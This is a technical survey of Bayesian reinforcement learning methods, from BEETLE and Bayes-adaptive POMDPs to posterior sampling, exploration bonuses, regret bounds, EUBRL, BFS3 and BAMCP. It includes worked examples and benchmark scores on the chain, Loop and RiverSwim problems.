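With 40 unknowns on the chain, BEETLE scores much lower than the mean model. Its score of 1,754 is close to what an agent earns by going back from each of the first three states. Posterior sampling, which acts on one model drawn at random from the belief, had already scored 3,158 on this version of the chain in 2000.

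The mean model scored 3,078, but its score varies widely between runs. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) repeated the test 10,000 times with a slightly different prior. The agent averaged 3,287, but it often got stuck with a poor policy, and up to a tenth of the runs ended below 2,518.

Poupart and colleagues also tried a cruder method that restricts each unknown distribution to 100 random possibilities and solves the resulting POMDP. The chain problem then has 500 hidden states with one unknown distribution, 50,000 with two, and 5 × 10²⁰ with ten, where the program ran out of memory. With one and two unknowns, the method scored 3,661 and 3,651, slightly above BEETLE. In handwashing with eight unknowns, it scored only 990, probably because 100 random possibilities cover the possible kinds of user too thinly.

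The results on the chain with two unknowns show that planning to learn can beat the mean model, but not that BEETLE is needed to do so. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) found that adding a simple bonus for uncertain actions gave scores of 3,637 to 3,642 on the same version. According to that paper, the versions with one and two unknowns are so easy that they only separate the mean model from the other methods. The handwashing problem with eight unknowns is better evidence for BEETLE, which beat both of its rivals there by about 90 points.

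### Why 40 unknowns are too many

*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) attributes BEETLE's low score to the size of the parameter space, which makes it hard to finish planning over future beliefs. Poupart and colleagues explain the score similarly, saying that a policy computed in advance has to work for every possible model, and that with 40 unknowns there are too many kinds of model to prepare for.

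A uniform prior gives almost no weight to models like the real chain. Under this prior, the probability that *a* has at least a 0.8 chance of moving forward from a given state is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. For all five states, it is about 10⁻¹⁴. BEETLE also collects its hyperstates with a random policy, which rarely gets far along the chain, so few of the 2,000 sampled beliefs are likely to resemble those of an agent that has learned to reach state 5.

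Wang, Won and colleagues (2012) met the same obstacle with a different planner in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. They drew a list of models from the prior and solved the POMDP that assumes one of them is the true model. On the chain with 40 unknowns, the planner scored 1,661 with 10 models, 1,630 with 100 and 1,646 with 1,000. When they added the true model to the list, the scores rose to between 3,638 and 3,655. The planner could therefore handle the chain well enough, but random draws from the 40-dimensional space never came close to the true model.

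Wang and colleagues also point out that the chain test measures performance in one environment, while a Bayesian planner aims for the best average over the prior. Even an exact Bayes-optimal agent might therefore score well below 3,677, so a low score alone does not prove that an agent plans badly. But the mean-model agent started from the same uniform prior and earned 3,078, so the prior did not prevent an agent from learning the chain within 1,000 steps.

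BEETLE works best when a designer has already supplied nearly everything about the environment and the agent has only a few numbers to learn. But good exploration could help an agent with 40 unknowns more than one with two, because it has much more to learn.

### Stronger priors

Poupart and colleagues then tested priors that favor the true transition probabilities. They set each Dirichlet count to 1 plus *k* times the true probability, so *k* = 0 gives the uniform prior. On the full chain, *k* = 30 is like giving the agent 30 accurate observations of each of the ten state-action pairs, or 300 in total.

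| *k* | Prior mean chance that *a* moves forward on the chain | Chain, 40 unknowns | Handwashing, 8 unknowns | Handwashing, 270 unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1,754 | 1,082 | 385 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3,453 | 1,056 | 540 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 2,034 | 1,097 | 1,056 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 3,656 | 1,106 | 1,056 |

Stronger priors help because they narrow the range of beliefs the agent is likely to reach, so the same 2,000 samples and 200 basis functions cover it better. But the improvement on the chain is uneven. The score drops by 1,419 between *k* = 10 and *k* = 20, far more than the margins of 47 and 57 printed with the two scores. Poupart and colleagues write only that stronger priors generally help.

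The prior is unlikely to explain the drop by itself. At *k* = 20 and the usual discount factor of 0.95, even an agent acting on the prior's mean would choose *b* only in state 1 and earn about 3,050 without any further learning. The approximations are a more likely cause. A different prior leads to different sampled beliefs and a different basis, and an unlucky sample can produce a bad policy. If all 500 runs used the same precomputed policy, a bad one would lower the reward in every run, and the printed margins would not show it. Wang and colleagues, whose method also depends on a random sample, computed a new policy before every run.

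These tests also use a prior centered on the true model. They show how much help BEETLE needs on large problems, but not how it would perform with a confident but wrong prior.

### Factored models

Tying requires some probabilities to be equal. When they aren't, a designer can often still reduce the number of probabilities by splitting the state into variables and specifying which variables affect which. For example, ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, so a full transition table for one action has 1,024 × 1,023 free probabilities, or about a million. If each variable's next value depends on the present values of only two variables, 40 probabilities are enough.

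Poupart and colleagues note that BEETLE works without modification on such factored models. The probability of a transition is now a product of several unknown probabilities, one for each variable, so each observation adds one to several counts, and each backup raises several exponents. The α-functions remain polynomials. Factoring reduces the number of unknowns but not the number of states, so a backup still adds up one function for every next state.

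### When the state is hidden

BEETLE assumes that the agent sees the environment's state. If the agent gets only a noisy signal of the state, it can't tell which transition occurred, so it doesn't know which count to increase. Poupart and Vlassis (2007), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, showed that the belief then becomes a mixture of products of Dirichlet distributions, with one set of counts for each sequence of hidden states the agent might have passed through.

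Suppose a pump starts in good condition and has an unknown probability of wearing out each day, with a uniform prior. A worn pump gives an abnormal reading 60% of the time, and a pump in good condition gives one 10% of the time. After the first day, the reading is abnormal. If the pump wore out, the belief about the unknown probability should be Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. If it didn't, the belief should be Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the first case has a weight of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 6/7, and the second has 1/7. The mean of the mixture is 0.619, so the operator has learned a little less than if the wear had been visible.

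Each further step can split every component into one for each state the system might have reached. With five hidden states, 20 steps can produce 5²⁰ components, or about 10¹⁴, before the agent merges those with the same state and counts. If the agent can see the state, its belief after 20 steps is still a single table of counts.

Poupart and Vlassis proved that the α-functions are still polynomials, with a separate value for each hidden state, and proposed an extension called PO-BEETLE. PO-BEETLE can project each function onto a basis, as BEETLE does, or keep only the terms with the largest coefficients. It can also avoid writing out the polynomials by storing the plan as a graph, with an action at each node and an edge for each observation. The graph grows only linearly with the number of backups, but computing a plan's average value from it requires sampling hidden states and models.

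The agent also has to drop components from its belief as it acts. Poupart and Vlassis suggest choosing at random which components to keep, with probabilities equal to their weights. An agent that always keeps the components with the largest weights could permanently lose one that is near the truth but starts with a small weight, before the evidence has raised its weight. Their paper has no experiments.

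### The Bayes-adaptive POMDP

Ross and colleagues developed a more general model of the same problem, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, between 2008 and 2011. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it, the hyperstate consists of the environment's state, the transition counts, and counts of how often each observation followed each action and resulting state. An environment with five states, two actions and three possible observations needs 50 transition counts and 30 observation counts. Because the agent cannot observe the state, it cannot know the correct counts either, so its belief is a probability distribution over hyperstates.

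*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this enlarged problem has finitely many hyperstates if the horizon is finite. With an infinite horizon the counts can grow forever, but Ross and colleagues showed that capping them high enough keeps the loss of value as small as desired. One more observation hardly matters when the counts are large. For example, raising a count from 800 out of 1,000 to 801 out of 1,001 changes the mean by 0.0002. The finite problem is still enormous, with up to 10⁸⁰ tables even if none of the 80 counts could go above 10. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, still describes exact value estimation in this model as intractable.

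Other researchers simplified the problem by giving the agent an oracle. In Minerva (2005), the agent can ask the oracle for the true state at any step, so it always knows which count to increase. Atrash and Pineau (2009) used an oracle that reveals the best action instead. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider an oracle for the true state unrealistic in many settings. Poupart and Vlassis argue that an agent with a full Bayesian plan does not need an oracle, because its plan already accounts for the value of the information each action provides, however noisy.

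When there are few unknowns, an agent can learn about a hidden environment without such help. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100, and opening the other door gives 10. Listening gives -1 and reports the wrong location 15% of the time. The agent didn't know this error rate, and its prior for the rate had a mean of 37.5%. With 100 sampled models, it earned an average total of 113 over 100 rounds. An agent that knew the true rate earned 126, and one that always assumed 37.5% earned only 7. An agent that knows the true rate is 97% sure of the tiger's location after two matching reports, while one that assumes 37.5% needs seven, and each extra report reduces its total by 1.

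## 2009 to 2013: sampled models and exploration bonuses, with guarantees

BEETLE planned through the agent's future beliefs, and it scored badly when 40 unknown probabilities made those beliefs too varied. Another family of methods uses less computation by keeping the belief but ignoring its future changes during planning. Acting on the mean model alone also ignores those changes and can leave the agent stuck, so each method in this family adds a reason to explore. Between 2009 and 2013, researchers proved for several of these methods that the agent acts badly on only a limited number of steps. Many of the ideas came from two earlier papers.

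### What knowing an action's value would be worth

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, used the value of perfect information, a quantity from decision theory. Learning the true long-run value of one action in the current state would help the agent only if it changed the agent's choice. This happens when an action that looked inferior turns out to be better than the one that looked best, or when the one that looked best turns out to be worse than the second-best. For each action, the agent averages the resulting gain over its belief and adds it to the action's expected value. It then takes the action with the highest sum.

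For example, suppose action A is certainly worth 10, while B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B's expected value is 9. There is a one-half chance that B is better than A by 4, so learning B's value is worth 2. Adding this to B's expected value gives a score of 11, which is higher than A's 10, so the agent tries B. If B were instead worth either 7 or 11, its expected value would still be 9, but the information would be worth only 0.5. B's score would be 9.5, and the agent would stay with A.

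One try rarely reveals an action's exact value, so the score overstates the information gained from a single try. It also evaluates one action at a time and leaves out the value of a try that is useful only in combination with later ones. Dearden and colleagues therefore call the method myopic, and describe planning with the actual value of information as the most challenging direction for future work.

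The agent draws several complete MDPs from its belief, solves each one and uses the spread of the resulting values to estimate how uncertain they are. Repeating this at every step is slow, so Dearden and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first keeps the old models but reweights them. If a model gave the observed transition a probability of 0.8 and the belief as a whole gave it 0.5, the model's weight is multiplied by 1.6. The second redraws only the probabilities for the state and action just tried, then updates the values that depend on them.

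They tested these versions in a 56-state maze with flags to collect and a square with a penalty of 10 for entering. All did better early on than prioritized sweeping, a standard method that acts on a single estimated model. Fresh sampling scored best but took about ten times as much computation as repairing, and the reweighting version did not settle on a policy in some runs. Each average covers only ten runs.

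### Acting on one sampled model

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler method in which the agent draws a single model from its belief, finds the best policy for that model, follows it for a while and then draws again. Strens called this "Bayesian DP", for dynamic programming. It is now usually called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in bandit problems.

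Suppose an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.55 and an unknown action that succeeds with probability θ. Under a uniform prior, 45% of sampled values of θ are above 0.55, so the agent tries the unknown action 45% of the time. This rises to 70% after one success or falls to 20% after one failure. The agent chooses each action with the probability that the action is optimal under its belief, so it explores less as the belief narrows.

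Strens argued that the agent should keep each model for several steps, because exploring often takes a series of consistent moves. Suppose a possible reward lies four moves away, and half of the models in the belief make the trip worthwhile. An agent that keeps one model for the whole trip makes the trip half the time. If it drew a new model before each move and learned nothing on the way, it would complete the trip without turning back only one time in 16.

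Strens also tested posterior sampling on a problem called Loop, in which two loops of five steps meet at a starting state. Completing one loop gives a reward of 1 and completing the other gives 2, so the best possible total is 400 per 1,000 steps. Posterior sampling scored 377 in the first 1,000 steps and 397.5 in the second. It learned more slowly in a maze with 264 states, where it scored 750 in the first 20,000 steps, against 1,508 for a rule that sometimes picks the least-tried action. By the eighth period of 20,000 steps, posterior sampling had a small but significant lead, with 1,864 against 1,856.

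Posterior sampling does not approximate the Bayes-optimal plan. With one step left, the agent still tries the unknown action 45% of the time, although it can no longer use what it learns. It also never takes an action that only provides information. In the earlier example, one of ten arms pays and an eleventh shows which one. Every model the agent could draw already specifies the paying arm, so the agent never plays the eleventh. It therefore earns no more than an agent following the Gittins indices.

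### Merging several samples

BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), which Asmuth and colleagues introduced in 2009, draws K models instead of one and merges them. In each state of the merged model, the agent can choose both an action and which of the K models determines the result, so two actions and five models give it ten options. The agent solves the merged model and, in the real environment, takes the action from each chosen option. It draws new models whenever it has tried some state-action pair a set number of times, B.

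Suppose one sampled model gives a forward move a 0.9 chance of success in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and another gives it 0.4 and 0.8. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.27 in the first model and 0.32 in the second. In the merged model it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because the agent can use the first model in state 1 and the second in state 2.

This optimism is deliberate. If the optimistic plan is right, the agent earns well, and if it is wrong, the agent gathers data where its model was mistaken. The sampling makes optimism likely because, given the agent's data, the true environment is itself like a draw from the belief. With nine sampled models, there is at most a one in ten chance that the true environment offers more from a given state than all nine of them. (The cruder argument in the paper's proof requires 59.)

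With K = 5 and B = 10, BOSS earned 3,003 on the chain with 40 unknowns, far more than BEETLE's 1,754 but slightly less than posterior sampling or the mean model. Guez and colleagues say that BOSS explores too much and is sensitive to the parameter that controls resampling. Castro and Precup later made the number of samples depend on how uncertain the belief is. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that this change saved computation and raised rewards.

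### A bonus for actions tried seldom

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, returned to the mean model and added an exploration bonus to its rewards. With h steps left in the plan, their agent solves

V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β/(1 + N(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(h − 1, s′) ].

Here P is the mean model, β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus, and N(s, a) is the total count for the state and action, including the prior's pseudo-observations. The agent holds the counts fixed while planning, so it can use ordinary value iteration. After each real step, it updates the counts and plans again.

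In the example with the sure payment of 0.55, let β = 1. The agent has nothing left to learn about the sure action, so that action gets no bonus. The uniform prior counts as two pseudo-observations, so the unknown action starts with a mean of 0.5 and a bonus of 1/3, for a total of 0.833, and the agent tries it. After a failure the total is 0.333 + 0.25 = 0.583, so the agent tries again. After a second failure the total is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, and the agent switches to the sure payment for good.

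### Two standards of success

Guarantees for such agents compare them with either the Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior or the best policy for the true environment, which an agent could follow from the start only if it knew the environment. Under either standard, the guarantee is that with high probability the agent's expected reward is within ε of the standard's on all but a certain number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the exceptions can come at any time.

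The second standard is harder to meet, and even a Bayes-optimal agent, which meets the first, can fail it. Suppose the sure action gives a reward of 0.75 and the discount factor is 0.95. Under a uniform prior, the unknown action's Gittins index is 0.761, so the agent tries it. If the first try fails, the index drops below 0.75 and the agent chooses the sure action forever. If θ is 0.9, the agent abandons the unknown action at least 10% of the time, and its expected discounted reward from then on is 15 instead of the 18 it would get from the unknown action.

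BOSS meets the second standard, provided that the environment really is a draw from the prior, K and B are large enough, and the belief narrows quickly enough around the truth. The bonus of Kolter and Ng meets the first. Their theorem sets β = 2H², where H is the number of steps in each plan, and assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and independent Dirichlet priors. The agent stops updating a state-action pair once its count exceeds 4H³/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is then within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent on all but about

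(SAH⁶/ε²) log(SA/δ)

steps, up to a constant, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. At the time, the usual bound for the second standard was larger, about S²AH⁶/ε³ without its logarithms.

These are worst-case figures. For five states, two actions, H = 6, ε = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7 million steps before multiplying by the constant. On the chain, Kolter and Ng found that β = 2.5 worked much better than the 72 the theorem requires.

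### Why a 1/n bonus meets one standard and not the other

Such a bonus shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of tries. That is enough to match the Bayes-optimal agent, which improves on a plan made with the mean model only by allowing for changes in its belief. These changes are small once the counts are large. Kolter and Ng show that adding one to a Dirichlet count changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + N) in total. In outline, a change of that size can affect the value of the remaining steps by at most H times as much, and it can do so at each of H steps, so a bonus of 2H²/(1 + N) covers everything the Bayes-optimal agent could gain by learning. The value the agent expects from its plan is therefore never lower than what the Bayes-optimal agent could earn.

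When N reaches 4H³/ε, the bonus falls to ε/(2H) per step, or at most ε/2 over the plan. The agent then either stays among well-known pairs, where its plan is nearly right, or has a fair chance of reaching a pair it knows less well. The second case can't occur too often, because each such visit adds to the pair's count, which only has to reach 4H³/ε for the pair to become well known.

To match the best policy for the true environment, the agent must also allow for errors in what it has already learned. After n tries, the observed success rate typically differs from the true one by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus that shrinks faster than this can be too small. If the bonus is at most β/nᵖ for some p greater than 1/2, there is an environment in which, with probability above 15%, the agent does worse than the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number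 of steps.

The proof uses two arms. One succeeds 75% of the time, and the other gives a known payment slightly below 0.75. Suppose that payment is 0.74 and the bonus is 1/n. The first arm has about a 15% chance of succeeding 70 times or fewer in 100 tries. With exactly 70 successes, its score is 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71, so the agent switches to the second arm. Choosing the second arm gives the agent no new information, so it never returns to the first. A bonus of 1/√n would raise the first arm's score to 0.80, and the agent would keep trying it.

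The loss can be permanent but small. For a bonus of 2.5/n, the construction in the proof puts the two arms only about 0.019 apart. A bonus of 1/√n avoids this permanent loss but makes the agent explore much longer. On the chain, Kolter and Ng's bonus earned more than a 1/√n bonus, even though they chose the best β for each.

### Bonuses from variance and imagined transitions

A bonus based only on how often an action has been tried ignores any other prior information about that action. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, instead bases the bonus on the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the action's reward and transitions. This measures the agent's ignorance, so it goes to zero with enough data even if outcomes stay random.

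The machine's new setting either always yields 1, with probability 0.4, or always yields 0. Before the first trial, the belief's standard deviation is 0.49. One trial reveals which payoff the setting gives, so the bonus drops to zero. If the trial yields 0, a bonus based on counts would continue to favor the setting even though the agent knows it is useless. With a prior that links different states, an observation in one state can also change the bonus in another.

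The guarantee relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity lies many standard deviations from its mean. A large enough multiple of the standard deviation therefore makes the plan optimistic about the true environment with high probability. Under independent Dirichlet priors, the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n, and the method meets the second standard.

BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions), from *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (Araya-López, Buffet and Thomas, 2012), makes the transition probabilities optimistic. When planning an action, the agent adds η imagined transitions to whichever next state has the highest value. With counts of one success and one failure and η = 2, it plans with a success probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2. With 50 of each, the two imagined successes raise the probability only to 0.51.

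A probability can't exceed 1 however large η is, but a bonus added to the reward has no such limit. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that Kolter and Ng's bonus can beat BOLT with a well-tuned β, but that BOLT is less sensitive to its parameter. BOLT's guarantee uses the first standard. BOLT takes longer to plan because it considers one version of each action per possible next state, which multiplies the planning time by the number of states. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) later varied the amount of optimism with the uncertainty about each state-action pair. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, this helped when the prior was good and could hurt when it was not.

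### A regret bound for posterior sampling

Posterior sampling had no comparable guarantee until Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it one. They assume that the agent acts in episodes of H steps, after each of which the environment restarts, and that it draws one model at the start of each episode. Over T steps, its expected regret is at most of the order of

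HS√(AT log(SAT)).

This is Bayesian regret, measured against the best policy for the true environment. The bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per step falls toward zero. Doubling the number of states or the length of an episode roughly doubles the bound, while doubling the number of actions raises it by about 40%.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution. Their best achievable values are therefore equal on average, so we can replace the unknown best value in the true environment with the value of the agent's policy in the sampled model. Expected regret then equals the average difference between the policy's value in the sampled model and its value in the true environment.

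A single step of the running example illustrates this. An agent that knew θ would average a reward of 0.651. Posterior sampling takes the unknown action 45% of the time and averages 0.5275, for a regret of 0.124. The sure action gives exactly the reward the agent expected, but when the agent takes the unknown action, the sampled θ averages 0.775 while the actual reward averages 0.5. That shortfall of 0.275, 45% of the time, accounts for the full 0.124. Since all the regret arises on steps where the agent learns something, it can't go on for long at the same rate.

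Restarts limit the damage from a mistake, because one bad episode can lose at most H in reward and the next starts over. Without restarts, a mistake could affect every later step. Osband and colleagues also tested a version without restarts, but their theorem does not cover it. That version draws a new model whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

The main test was RiverSwim, a row of six states in which swimming left with the current leads to a small reward and swimming right against it leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a total regret of 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2, a non-Bayesian method that plans with the most optimistic model the data allow. Without restarts, the figures were 106 and 3,640. The theorem explains little of this success, because with the constants in the proof, the regret bound for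 RiverSwim exceeds the number of steps until about 16.5 million steps, and so gives no useful guarantee before then.

The theorem bounds regret averaged over the prior, so for a class of environments with a prior probability of 1%, it guarantees only that the average regret within that class is at most 100 times the overall bound.

### Tightening the bound

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reduced the bound to H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The new bound grows with √S instead of S, so it is ten times smaller for 100 states. The proof requires an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, whereas the 2013 theorem allows any prior.

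*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, September 2026) removed that restriction. It allows the environment's rules to differ from one step of an episode to the next. For K episodes, it proves a bound whose leading term is √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithms, under any prior. Since T = HK, this is again H√(SAT). No algorithm can have a smaller worst-case bound in this setting, so the unmodified method from 2000 is as good as possible by this measure.

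The analysis was difficult because a sampled model and the values computed from it are not independent. If the model overestimates the chance of reaching a state, it may also overestimate that state's value. The 2013 proof allowed for every possible combination of such errors, which introduced the extra factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare the sampled and true models separately with the observed frequencies, using each model's own values. Only the difference between the two sets of values still requires the worst-case treatment, and they show that this difference shrinks along with the regret.

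A second term of about S²AH² remains. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it dominates until the number of episodes K reaches S³AH, which is 8,640 for a problem the size of RiverSwim. The theorem also assumes that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and solves each sampled model exactly, which is realistic only for small problems or convenient priors.

### EUBRL

In *EUBRL*, published in December 2025, Jianfei Ma and Wee Sun Lee of the National University of Singapore return to exploration bonuses. They object that the usual bonus is added to an estimated reward even when that estimate is unreliable. Their agent instead plans on the mean model with the reward

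(1 − P) × mean reward + P × E,

where E measures the agent's uncertainty about the action and P is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows little, it mostly ignores its reward estimate and seeks out uncertainty. As it learns, the estimate gradually takes over.

Suppose the sure payment is 0.55 and E is three times the standard deviation of the belief about θ. Under the uniform prior, E is at its maximum of 0.866, so P is 1 and the estimated reward of 0.5 has no weight. The unknown action's score is therefore 0.866, which is above 0.55, so the agent tries it. After one failure, E is 0.707, P is 0.816 and the score is 0.638, so the agent tries again. After two failures, the score falls to 0.472 and the agent switches to the sure payment.

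Ma and Lee prove guarantees by the second standard for discounted problems without restarts. The regret over T steps is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²,

apart from logarithms. This matches the best possible rate once T exceeds S³A/(1 − γ), which is 5,000 steps for a problem the size of the chain with γ = 0.95. They prove a similar result for the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε from optimal. Both results compare the agent with the best policy from the state it is in at each step, so they leave out the cost of having reached a bad state in the first place.

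The theorems apply to priors under which uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n. Dirichlet priors for transitions qualify, as do normal priors for average rewards when the noise level is known. When it is unknown, a common choice is the normal-gamma prior, but its uncertainty depends on how much the observed rewards vary. In a deterministic environment they don't vary, so the uncertainty can vanish too soon. Ma and Lee used this prior in their experiments because it adapts to different noise levels, so the theorems do not cover all of their tests. They also prove that a confidently wrong prior can make the method fail forever.

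Their results for 1,000 steps of the chain and Loop include RMAX, a non-Bayesian method that assumes the highest possible reward for any action it has not tried often enough.

| Method | Chain, 40 unknowns | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model | 3,078 | 233 |
| RMAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Known model | 3,677 | 400 |

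EUBRL has the highest score of the learning methods on both problems, but its lead is not always meaningful. On the chain, a 1/√n bonus scored 3,462 and the variance-based bonus 3,465, while EUBRL's standard error is 16. The posterior-sampling figures are the same as those Strens published in 2000.

The methods differ more on harder problems. DeepSea is a square grid with the main reward in one far corner and a small penalty for each move toward it. An agent that explores at random needs exponentially more data as the grid grows. Most methods solved the deterministic version, but posterior sampling did worse on larger grids, which Ma and Lee suspect is because it drew new models too often. In a version with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged exploration solved the task in all 20 runs at each grid size.

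Ma and Lee also designed LazyChain, in which the agent starts in the middle of a row and can stand still for a reward of 0 or move for a reward of −1. Each end is ten moves away. After nine moves at −1 each, the tenth gives a reward of 9 at the left end, for a net reward of 0, or 19 at the right end, for a net reward of 10. The agent must accept a long series of losses to discover this. EUBRL succeeded more often than the other methods, and it needed fewer steps with parameter tying, in which all states share one Dirichlet distribution.

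## 2011 to 2014: searching a tree of possible futures

Like BEETLE, tree search plans through the agent's future beliefs, but it starts from the agent's current hyperstate instead of preparing for all of them in advance. The agent looks ahead from there, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) points out the disadvantage that this can require a lot of computation before each action.

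### Full forward search

The simplest method considers every action in the current hyperstate and every next state that could follow. It updates the belief for each outcome and repeats this down to a fixed depth. It then works backward, averaging over next states and choosing the best action at each hyperstate. The earlier look-aheads for the sure and unknown actions were small trees of this kind.

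On the chain with five states and two actions, each node has up to ten children, so a tree ten steps deep has up to 10 billion leaves. With γ = 0.95, those ten steps account for only 40% of the total discounted weight.

In 1999, Kearns, Mansour and Ng reduced the branching with sparse sampling, which draws C random next states for each action instead of listing them all. With A actions and depth d, the tree has about (AC)^d nodes, regardless of how many states the environment has. The method needs a simulator, and a Bayesian agent can use its own belief as one by drawing a model and then drawing a next state from that model. The tree can still be very large. Four actions, five draws and 15 steps give 20¹⁵ nodes, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, and much of the computation goes into actions that are clearly bad.

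### Bayesian sparse sampling

Wang, Lizotte and colleagues therefore grow the tree unevenly. At each decision in the tree, their program uses posterior sampling to choose which action to follow. Promising actions get more branches, and the tree stops growing when it reaches a set number of nodes. The agent uses sampling only to grow the tree, and chooses its real action by working backward through the finished tree.

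At a leaf, the program takes the highest average reward of any action under the belief and multiplies it by the number of steps left. Suppose the agent has three steps left and can choose between a sure payment of 0.55 and the unknown action. If the tree stops after one try of the unknown action, a success leads to a leaf worth 2 × 2/3 and a failure to one worth 2 × 0.55. Trying the unknown action first is then worth 1.717, which is close to the exact value of 1.725 and above the 1.65 from taking the sure payment three times.

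In tests with five-armed bandits, both kinds of tree beat the methods that did not look ahead, but the uneven tree did little better than ordinary sparse sampling. The uneven tree had a clear advantage when actions formed a continuous range and similar actions had similar rewards. These planning problems were deliberately easy, whereas in a general MDP the program would have to solve a new sampled model at every decision it passes through.

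### BFS3

*Learning is planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2012) describes a different way to choose branches. Its algorithm, BFS3 (Bayesian Forward Search Sparse Sampling), dates from 2011 and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. Each pass through the tree follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the sampled next state with the largest gap between its bounds, weighted by how often that state came up. If one state came up four times with a gap of 2 and another came up once with a gap of 5, the weighted gaps are 8 and 5, so the pass goes to the first. The pass updates the bounds on its way back up the tree.

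With four actions, five draws per action, a depth of 15 and 500 passes, BFS3 makes at most 3 million draws per real step, while full sparse sampling would build 3 × 10¹⁹ nodes. With enough passes, both methods choose the same action.

Asmuth and Littman prove that BFS3 acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. They assume that the search would plan well if given the true model, and that N observations of a state-action pair are enough to predict its outcomes accurately. The agent ignores observations of a pair after the first N, so its belief changes at most N times per pair. If the search stops too early, it overestimates values, which leads the agent to explore what it has not yet learned. The assumption about the search is strong because in a "combination lock", where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward, the search may have to try every sequence,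 or 32,768 for two actions and 15 steps.

BFS3 earned more reward with more computation on Wumpus World, a small maze with hidden pits and a monster, in which the agent knows the correct prior over mazes. Its average reward was 0.267 with 500 passes per step, 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A simpler method, which used a tuned bonus based on the belief's variance and did not search a tree of beliefs, scored 0.508, about the same as BFS3 with 5,000 passes.

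BFS3 can use any prior from which the agent can draw models. In a task about painting and polishing four cans, BFS3 could not find a good policy in a reasonable time with independent Dirichlet priors, but it found one in about ten trials with a prior under which all cans behave alike. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that such assumptions let BFS3 handle problems with up to 10¹⁶ states. But BFS3 has to draw from an updated belief at every node, which is slow when updating the belief takes more than adding to a count.

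### BAMCP

BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, avoids these updates. Before each real action, it runs many simulations from the current hyperstate. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw one complete model from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree, choosing each action by a rule that balances its average result so far against how seldom the search has tried it. Draw each next state from the model chosen in step 1.
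3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
4. Continue from there with a simple rollout policy, still in the same model, until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
5. Add up the discounted rewards and update the average of every action taken in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. For the next real step, it draws from the updated belief.

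The rule in step 2 comes from UCT (Upper Confidence bounds on Trees), a search method known for its success in computer Go. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h, a) ),

where h is the history at the node, Q(h, a) is the action's average result there, N(h) and N(h, a) count visits to the node and tries of the action, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 3 and the search has visited a node 100 times. It has tried one action 80 times, with an average of 10.2, and another 20 times, with an average of 9.9. Their scores are 10.92 and 11.34, so it tries the second action next. If the second action keeps averaging less, the search will return to it less and less often, but will never drop it completely.

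### Why one draw at the root is enough

Each simulation keeps the same model throughout, but the search still accounts for how the agent's belief will change as it learns. Each node averages over many simulations with different models, and the models that reach a node occur there in the proportions given by Bayes' rule.

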